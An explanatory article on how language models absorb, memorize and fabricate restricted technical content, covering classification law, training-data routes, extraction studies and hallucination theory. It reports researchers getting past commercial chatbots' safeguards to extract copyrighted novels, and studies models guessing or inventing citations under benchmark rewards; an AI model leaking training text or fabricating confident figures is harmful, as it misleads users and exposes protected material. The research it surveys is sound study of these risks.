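# Dual-use knowledge in language models: recall, fabrication and removal of restricted technical content

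## Restricted technical knowledge and how it enters training data

Language models produce text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage continues. Developers train them on very large collections of writing, much of it from the public internet. Some of this writing concerns weapons, pathogens, computer intrusion and other subjects on which governments, companies or scientists try to restrict information. Much of it is dual-use knowledge, which serves legitimate work such as medicine or network defence but could also be used to cause serious harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) record in *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

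Readers cannot tell from a model's answer alone whether it recalled a technical figure, inferred it or made it up. Suppose someone asks a harmless question about a long-defunct weather balloon programme, and the model replies that the programme flew 214 balloons, that the largest held 81,000 cubic metres of gas and that the envelope was 19 micrometres thick. The numbers may come from a technical report in the training data. The model may also have inferred one of them from the others, or produced figures of about the right size with no source. In this case, the reader can find the report and check. If the programme were secret, most readers would have no report to consult, and the few people who could check the figures would not be free to say whether they were right.

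Even a figure from a real document can be wrong. Alabama Public Radio (2017) reported that a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, digitized old government films of nuclear tests and found that the official yield data based on them (the measured energy of the explosions) was wrong. A model that repeated the old official numbers exactly would still have given incorrect yields.

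### Kinds of restriction

Restricted content is technical information whose spread law, contract or professional norm limits. The limits work quite differently from one another.

Government classification is the most formal. In the United States, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets an authorized official classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, if it falls into a listed category, and if the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The categories include the development of weapons of mass destruction and the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. "Confidential" stands for expected damage to national security, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. The order exempts basic research with no clear relation to national security. (Nuclear weapons design also falls under an older statute,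 the Atomic Energy Act.)

Export controls apply to transfers, so an engineer may lawfully hold a technical drawing but commit an offence by emailing it abroad without a licence. US export rules mostly do not cover published information, so the same facts in a journal article may need no licence. Contracts and trade secret law protect proprietary information, and a company can keep a process secret even if its disclosure would harm only the company's shareholders.

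Scientists also withhold information by voluntary agreement, which lasts as long as authors and editors go along with it. In late 2011, a US advisory board on biosecurity asked two journals to leave methods out of papers on avian influenza. The board withdrew its request after the researchers revised the papers, and both appeared in 2012.

The hardest information to regulate is public in every part and hazardous only when somebody puts the parts together. A secret sauce recipe, for example, might be pieced together from a label that lists the ingredients, a supplier's brochure that mentions a quantity, and an interview in which a retired cook describes the order of the steps, though no single text gives the whole recipe. Under the executive order, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an association that the separate items do not.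 But that power covers only information the government owns, produces or controls. It does not apply to a private person who assembles the same information from a library, and it is poorly suited to a model trained on millions of documents at once.

### Public and unrestricted are different properties

Restricted information can be easy to find on the open web, and being there does not necessarily make it free to use. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* reports that WikiLeaks published more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents without authorization. Under the executive order, a leak does not automatically declassify anything, so those documents could be openly accessible and still be classified.

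Classified records can also lose their status while sitting unread in storage. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2010) automatically declassifies records of permanent historical value after 25 years, "whether or not the records have been reviewed", subject to exceptions. The government can keep some information classified for longer, including key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

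Web crawlers collect pages that are available to them. They have no information about a document's legal status unless the text mentions it, and that mention can be misleading. A declassified report may still include its old "Secret" stamp, struck through on paper but legible in the machine-read text. Restricted material may also be unmarked, as when a forum post paraphrases a leaked file.

### Pretraining, weights and supplied documents

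To see what happens to such a page once a developer has collected it, one needs a rough picture of training. The developer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model itself is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, the weights, which start out more or less random. Training software feeds in a stretch of text, the formula gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that really came next would have scored higher. For a text made up of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training pushes down the quantity

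$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Take the sentence "The lighthouse first shone in 1871", and treat the year as one token. If the model gives "1871" a probability of 1 percent, that token adds about 4.6 to the sum. If training has raised the probability to 90 percent, it adds about 0.1. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the date is true, who published the sentence, or whether they had any right to.

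Developers call this first and largest stage pretraining. In post-training, the next stage, they shape the model's behavior, for instance by teaching it to answer some questions and decline others. Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining, which uses very large datasets. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* refers to datasets with trillions of tokens. After training, developers deploy the weights without the corpus. The weights contain no list of documents and no index linking facts to their sources, though they can store some passages closely enough for the model to repeat them.

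A developer's control over restricted content depends heavily on who holds the model's weights. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 developers' flagship models. Five companies (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta) had published the weights for download. The other eight kept control of the model and offered access over a network. A company that keeps control can screen requests, alter the model or cut off a user. Once weights are open, anyone can copy and retrain them, and the developer cannot take them back.

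Answering from weights also differs from answering from a document. Many chatbots can search the web or read a file the user supplies, which puts the relevant text in the model's input and lets the user check the answer against the source. *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes a strict version of this, a chatbot named Terrier on the classified network of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Terrier searches more than two million documents and responds with results from the documents themselves, whereas an ordinary chatbot would compose a general answer. Its builders also had to make sure that users had the clearance and the need to know for each file. That kind of control depends on keeping the files separate. A model trained on the same documents would mix their contents in its weights, so access could no longer be restricted file by file.

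### Routes into a corpus

Governments themselves put a lot of restricted history online by publishing declassified reports, commissioning official histories and opening archives. *Weapons Physicist Posts Declassified Nuclear Test Videos to YouTube* (Scharping, 2017) describes how the Livermore team uploaded its test films after declassification. Films like these also lead people to write text about them, such as captions, catalogue entries and news stories.

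Research papers, patents and textbooks enter training data because their authors want readers to be able to use them. Researchers write methods sections so that others can repeat the work, and patent applicants must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. (The US government can order an application kept secret, but granted patents are public.) These texts are edited, mostly accurate and widely copied. They probably matter more for dual-use knowledge than leaked secrets do, because there are so many more of them.

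Governments sometimes publish sensitive material by mistake. In 2006 the US government took down a website on which it had posted captured Iraqi documents, after weapons experts warned that some of them contained sensitive nuclear information. In 2009 the Government Printing Office accidentally posted a report on American civilian nuclear sites that bore a confidentiality marking, and removed it once outsiders noticed. Removing the original page doesn't remove copies that people or web crawlers have already made, so a developer who trains on an old crawl may still include the documents. WikiLeaks published its material deliberately, but the effect on a training corpus is much the same.

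Forum posts and later commentary repeat all of this. Hobbyists summarize an archive, journalists quote the hobbyists, and somebody condenses the articles into an encyclopedia entry. Forty web pages may derive from one report but look like independent sources. Errors spread the same way. The old yield data from the test films had decades to spread through books and articles before the Livermore team corrected it, so a corpus may well contain the wrong figures far more often than the right ones.

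More historical records are also becoming machine-readable. Carr (2021) wrote in *Patent Collection* that the vast majority of Los Alamos's holdings were still undigitized. In an undated plan, Los Alamos National Laboratory estimated that its National Security Research Center had digitized less than 10 percent of its physical collections and catalogued less than 10 percent of that, or under 1 percent of the whole. In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* proposed software that would convert eight decades of nuclear reports, images and drawings, classified and unclassified, into searchable datasets.

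The department wants a secure archive with access controls at every classification level, so these plans don mean that weapons records are about to appear on the web. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, which appears to be a later edition, no longer lists digitization as a separate challenge, but it still includes plans for AI agents to draw on historical stockpile information. In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Jacob Wentz notes that classified nuclear weapons systems stay on closed networks, while AI training and data staging often take place in less restricted environments. A proposed American Science Cloud would share laboratory data with universities and industry. If old technical text reaches commercial models this way, the unclassified part will most likely get there first.

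### What developers disclose

Outsiders know little about which of these routes brought restricted material into any particular model's training data. The US Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, interviewed leading developers for *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The developers gave no details about their training data beyond what was in their public documentation, and many said it consisted of publicly available information from the internet. Because so much restricted material is publicly available, that answer does little to identify the routes involved.

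Disclosure had not improved a year later. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed the size of their data, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether any third party had direct access to it, and enough detail for others to replicate it. Eight companies disclosed none of the five, and only IBM disclosed them all. The average score was 15 percent. Some companies that released their model weights still disclosed little about their data. AI21 Labs scored zero on these criteria, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each scored one point, for size. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing what they train on.

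California and the European Union now require AI developers to disclose some information about their training data. OpenAI's and Anthropic's first filings under the California statute gave broad descriptions and omitted details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The template asks for the web domains a provider crawled, but the lab found that none of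 the providers had named specific sites. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of periodic copies of the web, without saying which version. Some described what they "may" do to remove illegal content, which leaves open whether they did it. More summaries have followed, including OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September.

Every Common Crawl release is public, but without the version number, outsiders cannot look up whether a given page was in the one a developer used. Finding the page would show only that the developer could have trained on it, since developers filter and sample what they collect. Not finding it would prove even less, because the same text could have come from a licensed collection or a copy on another site. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a legal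 note on the EU rules, explains that the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater, but will not audit the content itself. For most commercial models, then, someone who wants to know whether the balloon figures came from a real report has to work from what the model writes.

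## How models store and reproduce what they were trained on

A model could store the balloon figures in two forms. It might have memorised a sentence of the technical report word for word, so that the opening of the sentence prompts the rest, numbers included. Or it might have stored the fact that the programme flew 214 balloons, and give that number however a user words the question. Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, say that a model serving as a database must store a large number of facts and let users retrieve them by asking in different words. A model that can only recite a passage fails the second requirement.

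### Passages and facts

Both forms come from the same training. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues observed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) that the perfect solution to next-token prediction would be to memorize which token follows every stretch of the training text. Training pushes models towards this solution, although no model has room to memorize everything.

Suppose "The lighthouse first shone in 1871" appears on 500 web pages in exactly those words. Each time, the training software raises the probability of "1871" after that string, and the model doesn't have to connect the date with anything else. Now suppose 500 pages give the date in 500 different ways, such as in a table or a keeper's obituary. Linking the lighthouse to its year helps the model predict the date on all of these pages, while an adjustment tied to one wording helps with only one. A model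 that has formed this link can answer a question whose wording did not appear in training. Real training data mixes the two cases, since well-known facts tend to come with well-known phrasings.

A model's ability to recall a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in its training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts appeared in OLMo's public training data with how well the model recalled them. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall was 0.93. *LMEnt* (2025) found that in a smaller model, frequency alone did not determine which facts the model learned or later forgot. The stage of training at which a fact first appeared may also play a part.

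### Measuring a stored passage

To measure word-for-word storage, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted text that no model could have guessed. They inserted "canaries", random strings in a fixed format, into the training data. After training they looked at where the planted string ranked, by probability, among all the strings that could have filled the same format. If $R$ is the number of possible strings, then

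$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 R - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

One canary was "The random number is 281265017". Nine digits allow a billion possibilities, so the highest possible exposure is $\log_2 10^9$, or about 30, and a string halfway down the probability ranking would score 1. The planted number ranked first and was about 15 times more probable than the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. A casual user might still never have seen the number, because the most likely first digit was 0 and the canary began with 2.

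Later researchers mostly test ordinary text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) defines a string as extractable with $k$ tokens of context if it follows some $k$-token passage in the training data and the model, given that passage, continues with exactly that string. The model must use greedy decoding, always choosing the most likely next token. Testers usually have the model generate 50 tokens, about 25 words of English.

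Greedy decoding gives a yes or a no. Most chatbots draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same request can produce different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore ask how likely a passage is to appear at least once in $n$ samples. The probability of the passage in a single sample, $p_z$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Take 50 tokens from a cookbook's instructions for folding an omelette. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, the whole passage has a probability of $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61. At 0.9 per token the result is about 0.005, or one in 200. Over $n$ samples, the chance of seeing the passage at least once is

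$$1 - (1 - p_z)^n$$

A passage with a 0.1 percent chance of appearing in any one sample has about a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 3,000 samples.

The results depend heavily on the choice of test. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B, a research model with 2.8 billion weights (also called parameters), on 10,000 emails from the public archive of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. The greedy test extracted 1.3 percent of the emails, while repeated sampling could reach 9.04 percent. But when they required an even chance of success, sampling needed more than 17 attempts to match the greedy rate. The older greedy test can therefore overstate the risk when a user tries only a few times.

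### Size, repetition and context

In a 2020 study, Carlini and colleagues generated text from GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorized. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that more than 600 of these came verbatim from the training data. They included contact details, chat logs and code, and some appeared in only one training document. GPT-2 was still trained on those samples more than once, because OpenAI went through the whole dataset about 12 times, and a string can also occur many times in one document. Many researchers had assumed that large models stored almost nothing verbatim, because the models predicted new text nearly as well as their training text.

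That study proved that memorization happened but could not measure how common it was. In *Quantifying Memorization*, Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte dataset. They drew about 50,000 sequences from the Pile at each of several lengths, gave the models all but the last 50 tokens of each sequence, and checked whether the models produced the rest.

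"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" found that a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of sequences that could be extracted by 19 percentage points. To check that larger models were not simply better guessers, the study ran the same test on GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the sequences, mostly number series and stock phrases, against 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The models rarely reproduced strings that occurred only a few times, but the rate climbed steadily for strings with up to 900 copies, which is why developers try to remove duplicates. The largest model completed 33 percent of the sequences when given 50 tokens of preceding text and 65 percent when given 450.

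These percentages are useful for comparisons but are poor estimates of the total share memorized, because Carlini and colleagues deliberately oversampled text with many copies. They estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorized at least 1 percent of the Pile as a whole.

The effect of repetition also seems to depend on the size of the corpus. In the earlier canary experiments, Carlini and colleagues trained a translation model on 100,000 sentence pairs, and it fully memorized a canary inserted four times. They also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, on about a billion word sequences. A canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, meaning it was about 1,000 times more likely than a random alternative but still an unlikely output. The model showed no measurable memorization of canaries that made up one sequence in a billion.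 Both models were older kinds of network and much smaller than current ones, so the exact thresholds won't carry over.

### Memorized or just predictable

A model can also reproduce a sentence from its training data because the sentence is easy to guess. To account for this, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data with 5,000 from entries newer than that data. When asked for the next 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54 percent of the training passages. They estimated that about 1.84 percent would have matched without memorization, so predictability accounted for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization. When asked for 50 tokens, the model reproduced 0.74 percent of the training passages and almost none of the newer ones.

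In technical material, a dimension or a date may be only two or three tokens long, so a correct number alone is very weak evidence that a model memorized the document it appears in.

Exact matching can also miss memorized text that a model reproduces with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) found that allowing a few tokens to differ raised the extractable share of Wikipedia sequences for OLMo 2 32B from 1.42 to 2.57 percent. But looser matching also lets in more coincidental matches, particularly in computer code, where a function may have only one sensible ending. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo-3-32B completed 1.6 percent of a set of Python functions almost verbatim, compared with 1.2 percent for a reference model. Only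 0.5 percent of the functions met this standard for OLMo-3-32B but not for the reference model. Much of what models do memorize is also routine. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) describes many of the memorized code samples in the Pythia models as boilerplate.

### Whole books

Averages over random snippets give little information about any one document. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on the full text of 200 books. They counted a 50-token stretch as extractable if the model, given the 50 tokens before it, had at least a 0.1 percent chance of producing it exactly.

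Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. It had memorized only about 0.6 percent of sequences chosen at random from a large book collection in its training data, but nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Cooper and colleagues got it to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter novel from the book's first few words. It had memorized less than 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel in the same collection.

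Models probably memorize more of the popular books because copies and quotations of them appear elsewhere on the web. The seven largest models all memorized the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain famous lines that many websites repeat. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, but it could still complete the Bible verses and the Obama speech that one of the books quotes. Popularity does not explain the differences between models, however. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized 4 and 6 percent. Cooper and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in how companies train their models.

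A model can also store text that nobody will ever extract. In the 2026 work on matched comparisons, Cooper and colleagues set each book's threshold for memorization by the most predictable passage in a newer book by the same author. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage near the strictest of these thresholds would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to reproduce, which at 1,000 a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. They now reserve "extractable memorization" for text that meets the threshold and would also appear within a realistic number of attempts.

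All of these were open-weight models without a chatbot's safeguards. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The best runs on the first Harry Potter novel recovered 95.8 percent of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. The researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, while Gemini and Grok complied with a direct request. The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them. Most of the runs, which covered eleven copyrighted books, recovered 10 percent or less of the text.

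### How much fits in the weights

Models memorize much more of some books than others partly because they have limited capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so the models could predict them only by memorizing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on real text memorized details of individual examples until they reached capacity, then relied more on general patterns and less on those examples.

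Other estimates are lower. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier experiments with made-up facts that gave 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter with random labels. The estimates probably differ because the data, models and length of training differ, so there may be no single constant.

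Even at the highest figure, 3.6 bits per parameter, a model has little room to store its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its weights could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. A random nine-digit number takes about 30 bits, which is the average capacity available for about 15,600 tokens. This calculation assumes that a measurement made on small models holds for a larger one. Facts also take up this capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters, and 100 passes through the data, to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a large public database.

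### Rare and much-repeated restricted documents

If these studies' findings hold for restricted documents, a model is unlikely to memorize a leaked memo word for word from one obscure web page. It is much more likely to memorize a declassified report that historians have quoted for decades, or at least the most quoted paragraphs. The same should be true of facts, including incorrect ones, so a model would probably repeat the old yield figures if they appear more often in its training data than the Livermore team's corrections.

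Nobody appears to have tested this on restricted documents. The evidence comes from novels, emails, encyclopedia entries, code and random digits, and technical records could differ from these in several ways. Developers may train repeatedly on sources they consider valuable, so a report that is rare on the web may still appear often in training. A report can also repeat key phrases dozens of times. However, scans of the same document may contain different text-recognition errors, which would make the copies less alike and perhaps weaken verbatim storage.

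The test is hard to run on classified reports. Carlini and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a proper audit probably has to prompt the model with the training text, because much memorization shows up only with a long stretch of context. Anyone can do that with a novel, but outside researchers don't have the text of a classified report, and the developer may not know whether the report was in the corpus. A low average across many technical documents would not rule out a complete copy of one of them, just as Llama's average of 0.6 percent did not rule out a complete copy of *1984*.

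Even a reliable finding that a model holds no restricted document verbatim would not show that it lacks the facts in those documents. The model could still have learned each fact from pages that state it in different words.

### Disclosure to people who did not ask

Most of these experiments simulate someone who wants a particular text and already has part of it. Rabin, McGregor and Judd (2025), in *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation*, distinguish this case from one in which a user asks for something ordinary and gets sensitive training data in the answer. They tested whether two versions of OLMo-7B would disclose email addresses, phone numbers and secret keys (the passwords that programs use). For the first case, they gave the models code from the training data with the sensitive item masked. For the second, they gave them ordinary programming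 and mathematics tasks.

The newer version revealed sensitive data less often in response to ordinary requests but more often in response to targeted ones, so a developer who measured only one of these risks would have misjudged the other. With ten attempts per task, the share of ordinary requests that brought out sensitive data fell from 0.54 to 0.1 percent. The share of targeted requests that succeeded rose by 29 percent, to 2.41 percent. The newer training data contained far fewer email addresses and keys but 69 percent more phone numbers, which Rabin and colleagues suspect nobody had filtered out.

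On a single attempt, at most 0.05 percent of ordinary requests led to a disclosure, which would still mean up to 500 disclosures per million requests. Earlier evidence suggests that models also repeat training text without being asked to. Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorized passage among 1,000 sample outputs that OpenAI had published to demonstrate GPT-3. *Autocomplete*, an article on the German technology news site heise, mentions a 2024 ETH Zurich study in which up to 15 percent of the output of popular models matched text on the internet, though a match can be just a stock phrase.

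Restricted material calls for different precautions depending on whether the user sought it. Somebody who goes looking for a document may have enough of it to recognize the rest, and a developer can watch for such requests. A user who never asked for it has no reason to suspect that a paragraph in an ordinary answer comes from a restricted report, and may paste it into a public document. That user also wouldn't know whether the paragraph was genuine. In the targeted tests, Rabin and colleagues counted a plausible phone number as a failure if it was not the one in the training data, which they could check only because they had the original file.

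## Why a model invents technical detail

Fabrication is fluent output that is false and has no source, such as a plausible phone number that is not in the original file. Most researchers call this hallucination. A correct answer can come from recall, if the model saw the fact in training, or from reconstruction, if it never saw the fact stated but inferred it from other knowledge. A single paragraph can easily mix fabrication, recall and reconstruction.

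Suppose a model describes a canal-boat engine that a small workshop built in 1911. It writes, in the same confident style throughout, that the engine had one cylinder with a bore of 150 mm and a stroke of 200 mm, displaced 3.5 litres, and had a flywheel weighing 212 kg. The bore and stroke come from a museum catalogue in the training data. The catalogue doesn't give the displacement, but it follows from the other two figures, since π × 7.5² × 20 is about 3,534 cubic centimetres. No source gives the flywheel's weight. The model produced 212 kg because it is a likely number for a flywheel of that size, but it is wrong.

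Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives some direct evidence that models reconstruct answers. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found internal activity that represented Texas before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that activity with the pattern for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", so the model was combining two facts, not simply recalling a stored answer.

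Copied errors don't fit any of these categories. If the catalogue had misprinted the bore as 160 mm, the model would repeat the misprint and correctly calculate a displacement of 4.0 litres from it. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, models also reproduce familiar human misconceptions, so a wrong answer isn't necessarily a random guess.

### Facts that appear once

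*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes systematic facts, such as displacement, which follow from a rule, from arbitrary facts, such as the flywheel's weight, which do not. The paper proves that good predictors must get some arbitrary facts wrong.

The argument builds on a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher identifies 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. By this rule, the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 percent, the share of one-off sightings. Likewise, if 20 percent of the birthday statements in a training set are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, then about 20 percent of new birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays are missing from the set.

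A calibrated model's probabilities match the frequencies in real text, just as it rains on about 30 percent of the days when a good forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain. The model has to assign some probability to unfamiliar birthdays because real text contains them. But it has no evidence about which date belongs to which person, so nearly all of that probability goes to false dates.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". For arbitrary facts, they proved that with at least 99 percent probability

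$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of responses that are wrong and $N$ is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of those examples that answer a question answered nowhere else in the data. $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to answers it rates above a certain threshold and the share of real text those answers make up.

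With a billion birthday statements and a singleton rate of 20 percent, the second term is about 0.0055 and the third about 0.0050, so the model's error rate must be at least 18.9 percent minus $\delta$. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small, because if scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, further training would tend to make that adjustment.

The proof compares writing statements with the easier task of sorting them into valid and invalid. If half the statements in a sorting test are true and half are random errors, a model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting. For a birthday it has never seen, the model can do little better than reject every date. Rejecting every date gets the true half of the test wrong, which is a sorting error of 50 percent, so the writing error is nearly 100 percent.

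The theorem covers models fresh from pretraining and doesn't make fabrication inevitable in a finished product. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple counterexample. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never fabricates, but it is also badly calibrated as a predictor of text.

The singleton rate does not account for every fabrication. Training data mentions national capitals often, so the bound is close to zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong. But books and articles also appear repeatedly, in catalogues, CVs and other articles, and models have often invented references to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store such facts, and the limited capacity of the weights is another likely reason. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect errors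 about a declassified report that historians quote constantly, but the model may still make them.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple language models on 10,000 film facts at a time. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false output rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. Repeating some of the training examples, as few as 5 percent, made the models overconfident about those facts and cut fabrication by up to 40 percent. Developers usually remove duplicates, partly to limit verbatim memorization, so limiting memorization may conflict with reducing fabrication.

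### Why post-training leaves some guessing in place

Developers train models to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field scores models works against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model with a 5 percent chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed in 2025 gave no credit for "I don't know".

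Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, a model that is right with probability $p$ can expect

$$p - (1-p)L$$

points from answering and zero from abstaining. With a penalty of 3, answering pays only if $p$ is above 75 percent. A model that is 60 percent sure would expect to lose 0.6 points.

In the 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues tested four models on 4,326 factual questions, having each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this precaution reduced errors but lowered accuracy, from 71 to 61 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer seeking a high leaderboard position would have dropped it. When the questions stated the penalty for errors, the precaution improved all four models' scores. When that penalty was 3 points or more, all four models scored worse without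 the precaution than a model that always abstained.

This shows that ordinary scores can discourage a useful fix, but not that they caused the guessing. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, came closer to testing the cause, using 900 questions and open-weight models at several stages of training. Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8 to 56.7 percent. Asking for sources raised it sharply in post-trained models but not, on average, in the original base models. However, the increase was not concentrated where Naboulsi had predicted the incentive to fabricate would be strongest, and the models may only have been following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi's answer to whether rewards are to blame is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

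Training can make a model more or less likely to say "I don't know", which is text like any other answer. This counts against *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), which rejects the incentive account altogether on the grounds that a model only generates text, so it can only guess and never chooses whether to answer. Two models with about the same breadth of knowledge can evidently differ a great deal in how often they invent answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each answered 38.8 percent of questions accurately, but Llama abstained more often and fabricated 30 percent of the time, against 58.7 percent for Gemma.

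A better objection is that few people would put up for long with an assistant that abstains too often. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions in that benchmark. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes another explanation, that models fabricate because the human raters whose preferences guide post-training tend to favour answers that agree with them. This could operate alongside the benchmark incentive.

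### When a name is familiar but the facts are missing

To abstain when it should, a model needs an internal indication of what it can recall. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in Google's small Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They searched the model's internal activity for patterns that separated the two groups, and found one that appeared for the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another that appeared for the non-existent "Turquoise Submarine".

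The patterns affect what the model writes. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" pattern, the smaller Gemma model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar items. It also refused to answer when asked about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" pattern led it to invent facts about a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger models they tried.

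Anthropic found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but a signal for familiar names switches that default off. It answered questions about Michael Jordan but declined to answer about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the signal, the model answered that Batkin plays chess. The signal can also misfire without interference if the model recognizes a name but has no other facts about the person, and the model then produces a plausible answer instead of declining.

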